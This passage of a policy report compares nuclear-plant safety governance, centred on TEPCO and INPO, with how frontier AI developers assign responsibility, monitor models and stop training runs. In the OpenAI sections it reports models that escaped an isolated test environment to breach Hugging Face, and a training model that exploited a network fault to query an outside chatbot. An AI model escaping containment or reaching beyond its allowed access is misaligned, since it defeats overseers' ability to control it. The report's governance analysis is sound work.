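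On 27 December 2017 the Authority concluded that it had no reason to find TEPCO technically incapable of running the plant, which is a weaker conclusion than finding it fit. The commissioners had reasoned that the accident should be a lesson to everyone in nuclear power, and that it would be wrong to single out TEPCO as technically inferior. In October, Toyoshi Fuketa, the Authority's new chairman, had acknowledged at a press conference that TEPCO was a kind of special case. The Japan Times (2017) reported that members of the public shouted in protest when the Authority announced the approval.

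The review's main weakness was its heavy reliance on what people said. An executive who wants a licence will naturally promise to put safety first, and workers who know commissioners are coming have time to prepare their answers. The promises became more credible once the Authority could punish TEPCO for breaking them.

### From promises to binding rules

Every Japanese nuclear plant has operational safety rules, which the Authority approves and the company must obey by law. In 2020 the Authority made TEPCO write the seven promises into the rules for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. TEPCO first offered general wording about its "basic stance", but the Authority insisted on an explicit duty, so that breaking a promise would break the rules.

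The most detailed additions concern uncertain risks. TEPCO's slides for the final meeting in October 2020 set out five steps:

1. Staff collect information about risks, including information that is still uncertain.
2. They promptly tell the president about anything that might exceed what the plant's designers assumed.
3. The president decides on measures to reduce the risk, giving safety priority, and staff carry them out.
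4. Staff gather more information, and the president decides whether to do more.
5. The president confirms that the work is complete.

Under this procedure, the 15.7 metre estimate would have gone to the president in 2008. The president could still have asked the civil engineers' society to study it, but would have had to consider interim protection, such as waterproof doors, without waiting for the results. Step 2 is the weak point, because someone below the president has to decide whether a result is serious enough to report. A manager who considered the estimate unrealistic might have withheld it, though that would now be easier to recognise as a breach.

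The regulator also wanted to be able to hold the president negligent for an accident, and it asked for a signed legal opinion on whether the procedure would allow this. TEPCO's lawyers advised that receiving a report bears on whether the president could have foreseen the harm. A defined reporting system with written records increases the president's responsibility. TEPCO had planned to keep the records for five years, but at the regulator's insistence it agreed to keep them until the reactor is decommissioned and to publish how it responds to major risks.

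Few regulators have gone this far in making one named post answerable for what the company knows. The procedure would make it much harder for a future president to say that nobody had passed a warning on, but it does not settle how reliable a warning has to be, a question on which the Japanese courts disagreed.

### The security failures

The Authority approved the new rules on 30 October 2020. On 20 September, a TEPCO employee had used a colleague's identity card to get into the plant's central control room.

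A more serious problem came to light in January 2021. TEPCO had not properly maintained some of the equipment that protects the plant against intruders. Part of it had not worked for about 11 months, and the company had no effective substitute. The Authority's staff attributed the failures partly to a poor understanding of security and to a belief that TEPCO had no bad people. This resembles the overconfidence that TEPCO had found in its maintenance staff in 2002.

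The Authority rated the broken equipment red, its most serious grade. On 14 April 2021 it prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. This meant TEPCO could not load fuel and so could not run the reactors, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association (JAIF). The order stood for more than two and a half years.

In September 2021 TEPCO identified three root causes and drew up 36 corrective measures. The causes were weak awareness of risk, weak knowledge of what was happening at the site and a weak ability to correct problems as an organisation. In May 2023 the Authority's inspectors reported that a company-wide cost-cutting campaign called Kaizen (Japanese for "improvement") was an underlying cause of the equipment failure.

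That finding was awkward for Kobayakawa, who had promised in 2017 never to put profit ahead of safety. The failures violated the plant's security rules, which are legally separate from the safety rules that contain the seven promises. But cost-cutting that leaves a security system broken could do the same to a backup generator, so the Authority decided to check whether pressure to cut costs had also affected safety work.

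### The second review

In June 2023 the Authority decided to re-examine its 2017 conclusion before it considered lifting the order. The review would cover routine inspection findings, the results of the special security inspections, and TEPCO's record on the seven promises. To check the promises, inspectors examined records at the plant on eight days and at head office on two, according to dates given by the Authority's secretariat (原子力規制庁, 2023).

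They found no case in which cost-cutting had damaged safety work. Routine inspections since 2020 had produced six non-security findings, all in the lowest category. Two commissioners visited the plant on 11 December and watched staff from different departments discuss faults and how to correct them. They thought the discussion was livelier and more concerned with safety than under the old inspection system.

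Kobayakawa met the commissioners on 20 December. He admitted that information was easily lost between TEPCO's departments and levels of management, and said he would develop successors with experience at the plants. A week later the Authority found no reason to change its 2017 conclusion, lifted the ban, and returned the plant to ordinary inspection.

This review was better than the first because inspectors could ask for documents and compare TEPCO's promises with six years of conduct. In 2017, the commissioners mostly had to judge whether TEPCO was sincere. But some of the new checks were easy to pass. For example, inspectors checked whether the president had told staff that safety is never absolute, and a company can send that message every month without changing any of its decisions.

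TEPCO revised the seven promises during the review. The new wording requires the president to monitor the attitudes and behaviour of employees at TEPCO and its contractors, and to act on any sign of decline. The secretariat's assessment of the change shows that the oversight office, which originally monitored executives for the directors, now also helps the president with this.

### The evidence that management changed

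The monitoring committee's opinion of TEPCO improved over time. In December 2012 Klein said that getting accurate information from the company had at first been difficult, and that TEPCO still underestimated how hard it would be to change (Claims Journal, 2012). In August 2013 he urged it to speed up its reforms and criticised its attitude to disclosure (Dalton, 2013). By November 2015 he considered Kashiwazaki-Kariwa "much safer", though he was referring to physical improvements (The Japan Times, 2015).

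The committee later reviewed TEPCO's self-assessment and found "significant progress" in safety culture (World Nuclear News, *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*). In January 2019 it made proposals on governance, training, communication, safety culture and internal oversight, and it followed them up about a year later (JAIF). The identity card incident came within months. The committee had been right that TEPCO still had work to do on internal oversight, but a few meetings a year were unlikely to reveal that a security system had stopped working.

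Small lapses continued after the second review began. Someone misread a positive drug test and let the worker into a protected area. On 27 December 2023, the day the Authority lifted its ban, an inspector found construction work on the route staff would use to bring mobile equipment to unit 7 in a severe accident. TEPCO had not assessed whether the work could block the route. The secretariat put both lapses in the lowest category, and a large plant will always have some findings of this kind. The Authority warned against simply counting mistakes, because that would discourage people from reporting them.

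On balance, TEPCO changed its procedures more clearly than its habits. The president now has a defined duty to act on warnings, and the regulator can inspect the records. But the causes TEPCO named in 2021 were close to those it had set out to remove in 2013, and the cost-cutting happened under a president who had personally promised to put safety first. The favourable findings are also limited in an important way, because no reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had run since 2012, so managers there had not had to choose between a repair and a day's electricity sales.

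### The restart and its critics in Niigata

The plant also needed the political consent of Niigata Prefecture, where it stands. In 2017 the governor, Ryuichi Yoneyama, refused to discuss a restart until the prefecture had examined the causes of the Fukushima accident, its health effects, and the evacuation plans (JAIF). Japan Press (2017), a left-wing weekly, reported that local researchers and civic groups argued that the plant stood on soft ground and might have active faults beneath it. The prefecture finished summarising its inquiry in September 2023, under Yoneyama's successor, Hideyo Hanazumi.

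Most of these objections would remain even if TEPCO's managers were excellent, because a company president has no control over geological faults or public roads. Before the restart, the prefecture asked the national government for assurances on seven matters. The government has since reported on its progress, but according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), work was not complete at any of 88 places on the evacuation routes.

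Unit 6 restarted early in 2026 and entered commercial operation on 16 April. Yamaguchi (2026) reported from the plant, in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, that Japan needed the electricity during a global oil crisis. The reactor ran slightly above its rated output in October.

Unit 7 is still shut. The Authority requires each reactor to have a separate backup facility that could protect the containment after a deliberate aircraft crash, and TEPCO missed unit 7's deadline in October 2025. TEPCO had hoped to finish the facility in August 2029, but on 26 November 2026 it announced that the schedule for both units would change, partly because the concrete in some of the main structures had set unevenly. It gave no new date, but Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) put unit 7's delay at more than a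 year.

The same work could soon test how TEPCO's managers behave when safety costs money. In September 2026 the Authority changed how it calculates such deadlines, which moved Unit 6's from September 2029 to about April 2031. Before it found the uneven concrete, TEPCO had set a provisional completion date of September 2031. Unless the company makes up the time, it will have to shut down its only working reactor. That prospect will put its managers under pressure to accept concrete they might otherwise have replaced.

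## How AI developers assign and check responsibility for safety today

The main rules on frontier AI developers in the European Union, California and New York set no minimum experience, training or test of competence for executives or directors. They mostly cover who is responsible for a risk and, to a lesser extent, what directors hear about it. Within those limits, each company decides who may approve a training run, release a model or stop work.

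### Legal duties on management

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers managers in the most detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits a company to define who is responsible for serious risks at every level, from the teams that build the models up to the board. Somebody must also check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board or another independent body. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and let employees challenge decisions about risk.

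Under the Code, teams that test models should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs to understand biology. The Code sets no similar standard of expertise for the directors who receive the results.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the internal governance practices they use to carry it out, but the law doesn't specify what those practices should be. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but a company can reduce that risk by committing to less. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier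 Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, noted that new laws increasingly rely on them to hold companies to account.

SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. A developer need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive, which most of Philadelphia Electric's directors lacked in the 1980s. But directors will learn of a problem this way only if an employee recognises it and reports it.

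New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and may have removed this requirement.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote a separate document to meet these legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as applying parts of its existing safety policy to specific regulations (OpenAI, 2026). The framework assigns responsibility to companies, with OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for EU compliance and OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and those who may propose changes include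 the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

### Who approves a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its main safety policy, divides responsibility for a model's safeguards among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards the model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

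Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives brief the company's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee has formal authority to delay a release. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. At least one member could therefore question the technical evidence directly, but no law requires such a committee to include someone who can.

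OpenAI began rewriting its safety policy in August 2026, after its models escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. A cost of that size will tempt managers to reduce the monitoring when money or computing power is short, so a board should know who is allowed to do so.

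Whether OpenAI has kept enough of its own experts is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A British regulator would want to see which specialist posts exist and who fills them, because a company that loses its specialists may stop being an "intelligent customer", able to specify and judge the safety work it buys.

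### Safety cases and vetoes

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. It acknowledges that it will be difficult to match the rigour of nuclear power or aviation, because models develop unexpected complexity as they become more capable.

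Under the guidelines, several senior managers, such as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would also review the document, and each could veto the training run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect both. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI had started putting these recommendations into practice.

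Separate vetoes are stronger than a committee's recommendation because one well-informed manager can stop the work. But all three managers work for the same chief executive, and it is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule them. The performance reviews could also discourage managers from reporting incidents, as badly designed bonuses can at nuclear plants.

### Staged reviews and the order to stop

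OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out how the company handles a model from training to release. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). "Alignment" means getting the model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions.

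| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' everyday work, with access to the company's code and messages | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Among the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

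The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the process. The second stage deserves a board's attention because it happens before any public launch. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk, since the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

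OpenAI has also built a central system, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop the model. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier models in research stops too.

An incident on 20 September suggests that ordering a shutdown may take longer than carrying it out. A model in training found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A switch that works in 35 seconds will help less if the person on duty is unsure whether they are allowed to use it or fears the reaction to a false alarm.

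OpenAI lets any employee nominate an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The group's members are company leaders, so some of them may have to decide whether to publicise a failure in their own area.

### Anthropic's safety officer, board and trust

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, centres its safety arrangements on one post, the responsible scaling officer, created by its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, now holds the post. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly approved training and release decisions, and the company informed the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer also made sure that safety work had enough resources and told the board about any breach that posed a material risk.

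Anthropic's trust exists to give people without a financial interest some control over the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), which describes the filing with which Anthropic went public, reports that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A company owned by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders therefore have very little power to replace directors, whether or not those directors put safety ahead of profit.

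Most of the outside pressure on the board has to come from the trust, so the trust's members need to know when to doubt what the company tells them. The trust could have asked for an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The clearest recent example of someone stopping work at Anthropic came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Chief executives usually have the authority to end such delays as well as order them.

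### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's August report included a section on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to find problems in each one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

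The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

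METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Most of them concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

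A director could have come across any of the figures below. They sound as though they measure the same thing, but they don't.

| Figure | What it measures | What a director could ask |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster staff felt the best internal model made them, in informal polls | Are better models arriving any sooner? |
| 1.97 times | The acceleration implied by one indicator in the private August report | Why does the public version put us below two? |
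| 1.9 times | Growth in a combined benchmark score since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | How much does this change if we vary the assumptions? |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with other developers' models included | Was our earlier progress unusually slow? |

On the third question, the figure could lie anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. A director can see without advanced mathematics that a range this wide is a poor basis for saying that the company is below a threshold of about two. But they need to know that the threshold exists and that the public and private versions describe the estimate differently. They also need to ask what the company would change if the figure were slightly higher.

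Consulting an expert would not have settled the matter. METR's Thomas Kwa had argued in July that the acceleration was plausibly above 2, and some colleagues disagreed. The evaluators were not unanimous in November either, and a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A competent board would have had to decide on precautions while the experts disagreed, much as TEPCO's executives had to in 2008.

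McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of its current models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already interpreted the policy to mean that Anthropic had met the threshold.

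The public still cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to verify. The reason is serious, since everyone involved worries about a race between developers, but it does not apply to Anthropic's directors and trustees, who could read the unredacted evidence in confidence.

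### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require arrangements of this kind. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

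OpenAI has begun a voluntary programme of embedded assessments by outside organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first to take part. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure workspace on site. The protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the right to publish.

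Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Critics who make this objection usually argue that leading companies support rules that only they can afford to follow. The objection is somewhat persuasive against compulsory evaluators, because their visits would take up a much larger share of a small company's time. Congress could reduce this problem by covering only the largest developers, as California does. The objection is less persuasive against the waiting period, which would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

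At Anthropic, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but the company could refuse individual requests and decide what the public saw. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill to return may also hesitate to press a complaint. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let legislators see the full evidence. A law could instead give evaluators a right to documents and let them report in confidence to the government. Under Amodei's plan, the government would have the power to act on what they found.

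Evaluators also have to recognise warning signs when they see them. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's resident inspectors overlooked the same warnings as the managers. OpenAI has backed a California bill, AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors, and another on independent safety assessments. Auditor standards could make an evaluator's criticism more reliable, but executives and directors would still not have to show that they understood it.

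## Which nuclear arrangements could work for AI developers

AI developers could already adopt some of the nuclear arrangements for judging people, but others depend on conditions that AI development does not yet meet, such as long operating experience. The verdicts in the table are inferences from the nuclear record, and no government or AI company has proposed the whole set of arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it relies on in nuclear power | What AI development has | Could it work now? |
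|---|---|---|---|
| Examined operators | Stable tasks and an agreed list of what the job requires | Few stable tasks, apart from monitoring and stopping models | For those tasks only |
| Minimum experience | Decades of operation, and knowledge that stays useful | A few years, and knowledge that dates quickly | Only as a short minimum |
| Job-based training | Jobs that specialists can break down into tasks | Some such jobs, while others change with each model | Yes, with frequent revision |
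| Accreditation | Common standards and trained assessors | Early versions of both | In stages |
| Peer evaluation of executives | Companies that share a reputation, share information and fear the regulator | A partly shared reputation, secretive rivals and little to fear | Not yet |
| Competence that the company must prove | A company that knows its own jobs, and a regulator able to check | The first, but hardly the second | Yes, with weak outside checks |
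| Board as intelligent customer | In-house experts and directors who can stop work | Both, at some companies | Yes |
| Approval by name | A regulator whose judgement the industry respects | Few posts to approve, but no such regulator | For basic checks only |
| Suitability review after failure | Good records, and the power to keep a plant shut | Good records, but little legal power | Once a regulator has the power |

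### Examinations, experience and training

The NRC can examine reactor operators because their tasks change slowly. An examination for an AI company's head of research would soon be out of date. But watching a model during training and stopping it if something goes wrong is closer to a control room operator's job. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a model in September 2026. A company could test its duty staff by staging an alert and timing how long they take to order a stop. The task is narrow enough to have a pass mark, and it stays much the same whichever model is running.

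Nuclear-style minimums for years of experience would work badly for AI developers. Ten years, the 1971 American minimum for a plant manager, is longer than the basic design behind today's language models has existed. A rule could instead require one or two recent years in AI and count earlier work in another hazardous industry, where a manager may have had to order an expensive shutdown. Experience in AI also becomes outdated quickly, so the company would need to reassess people often, as British nuclear licensees do for skills that fade quickly.

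Job-based training adapts better to change because its last step is to revise the course after each incident. After its September incident, for example, OpenAI could have added practice in deciding when to stop a job. A new model may still create dangers that nobody has thought to train for.

### Accreditation and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a system similar to accreditation for AI, but broader. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the government would license independent verification organisations, and each very large frontier developer would have to retain one. The verifier would assess whether the developer's governance, risk monitoring and safeguards kept catastrophic risk acceptably low.

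Verifiers need agreed methods and trained people. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined one proposed framework for governing frontier AI. It found that the framework's most important requirements, including outside audits, relied on tools and expertise that did not yet exist, including evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expected these to take several years to build. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks even though it dealt mainly with one question, which shows how much work is involved.

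Assessors could begin with governance, which they can judge before anyone can measure exactly how dangerous a model is. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation, finance and other fields, and the median score was 18%. Some of the criteria may suit those fields better than AI, but with a median this low, assessors would still have many gaps to ask about.

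ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, proposes starting with government examiners and adding accredited private verifiers only once the market for them is robust enough to resist capture. This order seems sensible because a developer that hires its own verifier could look for a lenient one, whereas an American nuclear plant cannot choose between rival accrediting boards.

### An INPO for AI

The nearest thing AI companies have to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons from voluntary safety measures in aviation and four from those in nuclear power. They argued that similar initiatives could help with frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources. Five of their recommendations are for industry bodies such as the forum and two are for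 national regulators. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought the forum had "a very long way to go" to become an equivalent of INPO.

AI companies may share a reputation, as nuclear companies do. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust. In October 2026, Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI companies increasingly understand they are "hostages of one another".

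Understanding this may not be enough. Trout points out that US law has imposed shared liability on reactor owners since 1975, but this did not lead them to create an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident. AI developers also compete more directly than the utilities of 1979, most of which had their own service areas, so a developer might gain customers from a rival's accident. Nuclear plants also save money by operating safely, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, as Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho. An AI developer that skips a week of testing may face no such cost and release its model a week earlier.

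AI companies also share less with their rivals than nuclear operators do. INPO has 300 staff of its own and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier, but few AI executives would let a competitor's engineer watch a training run. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field is still in the early stages of developing ways to share safety information. However, evaluators don't have to come from rivals. Most of INPO's people are its own staff, and METR studied confidential data at Anthropic without being a competitor. An AI evaluator could report on executives to their own board and pass only general safety lessons to other companies.

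The weakest condition is the threat of regulation. On 29 September 2026, several technology companies joined a voluntary White House accord that promised independent audits and board-level supervision. Steinbock's *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) objected that the accord lacked effective enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) called for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back it.

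The Peach Bottom case supports them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) credits INPO with engineering the removal of two executives by sharing its warnings with the company's board and the NRC. But the executives left only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO also had no advanced reactor company as a member until TerraPower joined in July 2026 (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

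Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers an arrangement from financial regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the proposal as an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, similar to FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers. Reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that support for the idea was growing in July. FINRA also requires brokers and their supervisors to pass qualification exams, so a close copy would test people as well as models. However, the proposal Axios describes covers only models.

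### Liability and insurance

Insurance gives INPO some of its influence. According to Trout, a company must belong to INPO to buy a policy from NEIL, the nuclear companies' mutual insurer.

Trout's 2024 paper proposed basing AI liability on nuclear liability law. A developer would be liable for a catastrophe, or for an event that could easily have become one, whether or not it was at fault. Nobody else would be liable. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance, and the cap would keep premiums affordable. Trout doubted that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful.

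The 2025 article makes the insurance proposal more specific. Trout would require only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks, and would encourage them to own the insurer jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Joint owners pay in advance and lose money on each other's accidents, so they have a reason to monitor each other before one happens. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though that company did not fund the research.

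The cost of insurance is a serious obstacle. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, a tenth of the earlier paper's figure for the cap, and thinks insurers might charge more than 10% of the sum insured. At that rate, $1 billion of cover would cost over $100 million, compared with $500,000 to $5 million for a typical cyber policy of the same size. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests that Congress prepare a phased federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for losses too large for private insurers.

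The parties may also disagree about what counts as an AI incident, a difficulty that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) identifies. A company can usually say when and where a reactor pipe burst, but it is harder to establish how much a model contributed to a cyberattack that criminals planned with several tools.

Insurance would affect managers only indirectly. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which provides the plants' liability insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on the results. An AI insurer could ask which people approve a release, and charge more if none of those people could question the evidence. But ANI was already insuring plants before Three Mile Island, so this kind of inspection does not reliably prevent accidents.

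### Competence that the company has to prove

The British requirement for suitably qualified and experienced people fits AI better than a fixed qualification because it starts from the jobs a company has. A developer could list every role that affects safety, including those of the people who approve training runs, set the monitoring budget and accept test results. It could then decide what each role requires and test the people who hold it.

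A company could start without a new law, but someone outside it would have to check that its standards were high enough. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works and reports that researchers who study nuclear and other safety regulators stress that regulators need deep in-house technical expertise.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would embed federal examiners at the leading developers, an approach modeled partly on nuclear oversight. The examiners would check each model's safeguards against published hazard levels. Because they would be there every day, they could also check whether the people responsible for those safeguards were competent. But the proposal limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of business decisions, so they might not be able to question an appointment.

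### A board decides on a release

Suppose a developer's board must decide whether to release a new model next month. With help from the company's existing AI model, staff have written a safety case in which they argue that the new model's safeguards prevent it from giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Testers tried to get past the safeguards 2,000 times. The existing model graded the conversations and identified four in which the testers had succeeded, a rate of 0.2%. Staff then read 100 of the other 1,996 conversations, chosen at random, and agreed with every grade. A real safety case would cover many more dangers.

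A director with no technical training can ask how much those 100 conversations prove. If the grader had missed nearly 60 successes, staff would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none of them in their sample. So the true rate could plausibly be about 3%, 15 times the reported figure. If staff read 1,000 conversations and again found no mistakes, the grader could plausibly have missed no more than about four successes.

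The board can also ask the questions that the nuclear board asked about cracked graphite.

| Question | Answer in this case | Can developers answer it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Which assumption matters most, and what would show that it was wrong? | That testers tried the methods real attackers will use; a successful new method would disprove it | Only partly, because no test can cover every method |
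| What has nobody tested? | The final version, since the tests used one from three weeks earlier | Yes |
| Who in our own company has checked this, and did anyone disagree? | Two evaluators wanted another month | Yes, if the company records disagreement |
| At what point would we withdraw the model? | Nobody has decided | Yes, but the number would be a judgement |
| What else could we do to reduce the risk, and what would it cost? | Release the model to a few vetted customers first, and lose some sales | Yes |
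| Does anyone who wrote or checked this gain if we approve it? | Managers' bonuses depend on the launch | Yes |

The board can therefore get useful answers to most of its questions with today's methods. The withdrawal point is harder to set than it was for the reactor, because nobody can calculate what rate of dangerous answers would lead to an attack, whereas the nuclear engineers could calculate how many cracked bricks the control rods would tolerate.

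Using an existing AI model to help with the safety case creates another problem. The model has no financial stake, but the company may have trained it on much the same data as the new one, so the two could make the same mistakes. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) criticises the use of generative AI in nuclear licensing on similar grounds, citing oversimplification and risk. The developer's staff should be able to defend the safety case to the board without the AI model's help, just as a licensee should be able to defend a contractor's safety case.

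In this example, the board allows 50 vetted customers to use the model and postpones the general release. It orders tests of the final version and has staff read 1,000 of the conversations. It also decides in advance to block the general release if the corrected rate is above 0.5%, and records that this limit is a judgement. These steps take time, and a former OpenAI safety lead has argued that releases should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

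### Named managers and reviews after failure

Frontier developers are so few that a regulator could easily have time to approve their senior safety managers by name. Finding officials whose judgement the companies respected would be harder. The leading proposals, however, focus on models rather than managers. According to Axios, Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, but not one that approves executives.

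Finland's rule that the approved manager must have real authority could be useful sooner. A law could require each developer to name someone with the power to stop a training run or a release, and require the chief executive to tell the board before overruling that person. A regulator could also check the candidate for past dishonesty. Neither measure would do much to constrain a founder who controls the shareholder votes, since the founder could replace the directors.

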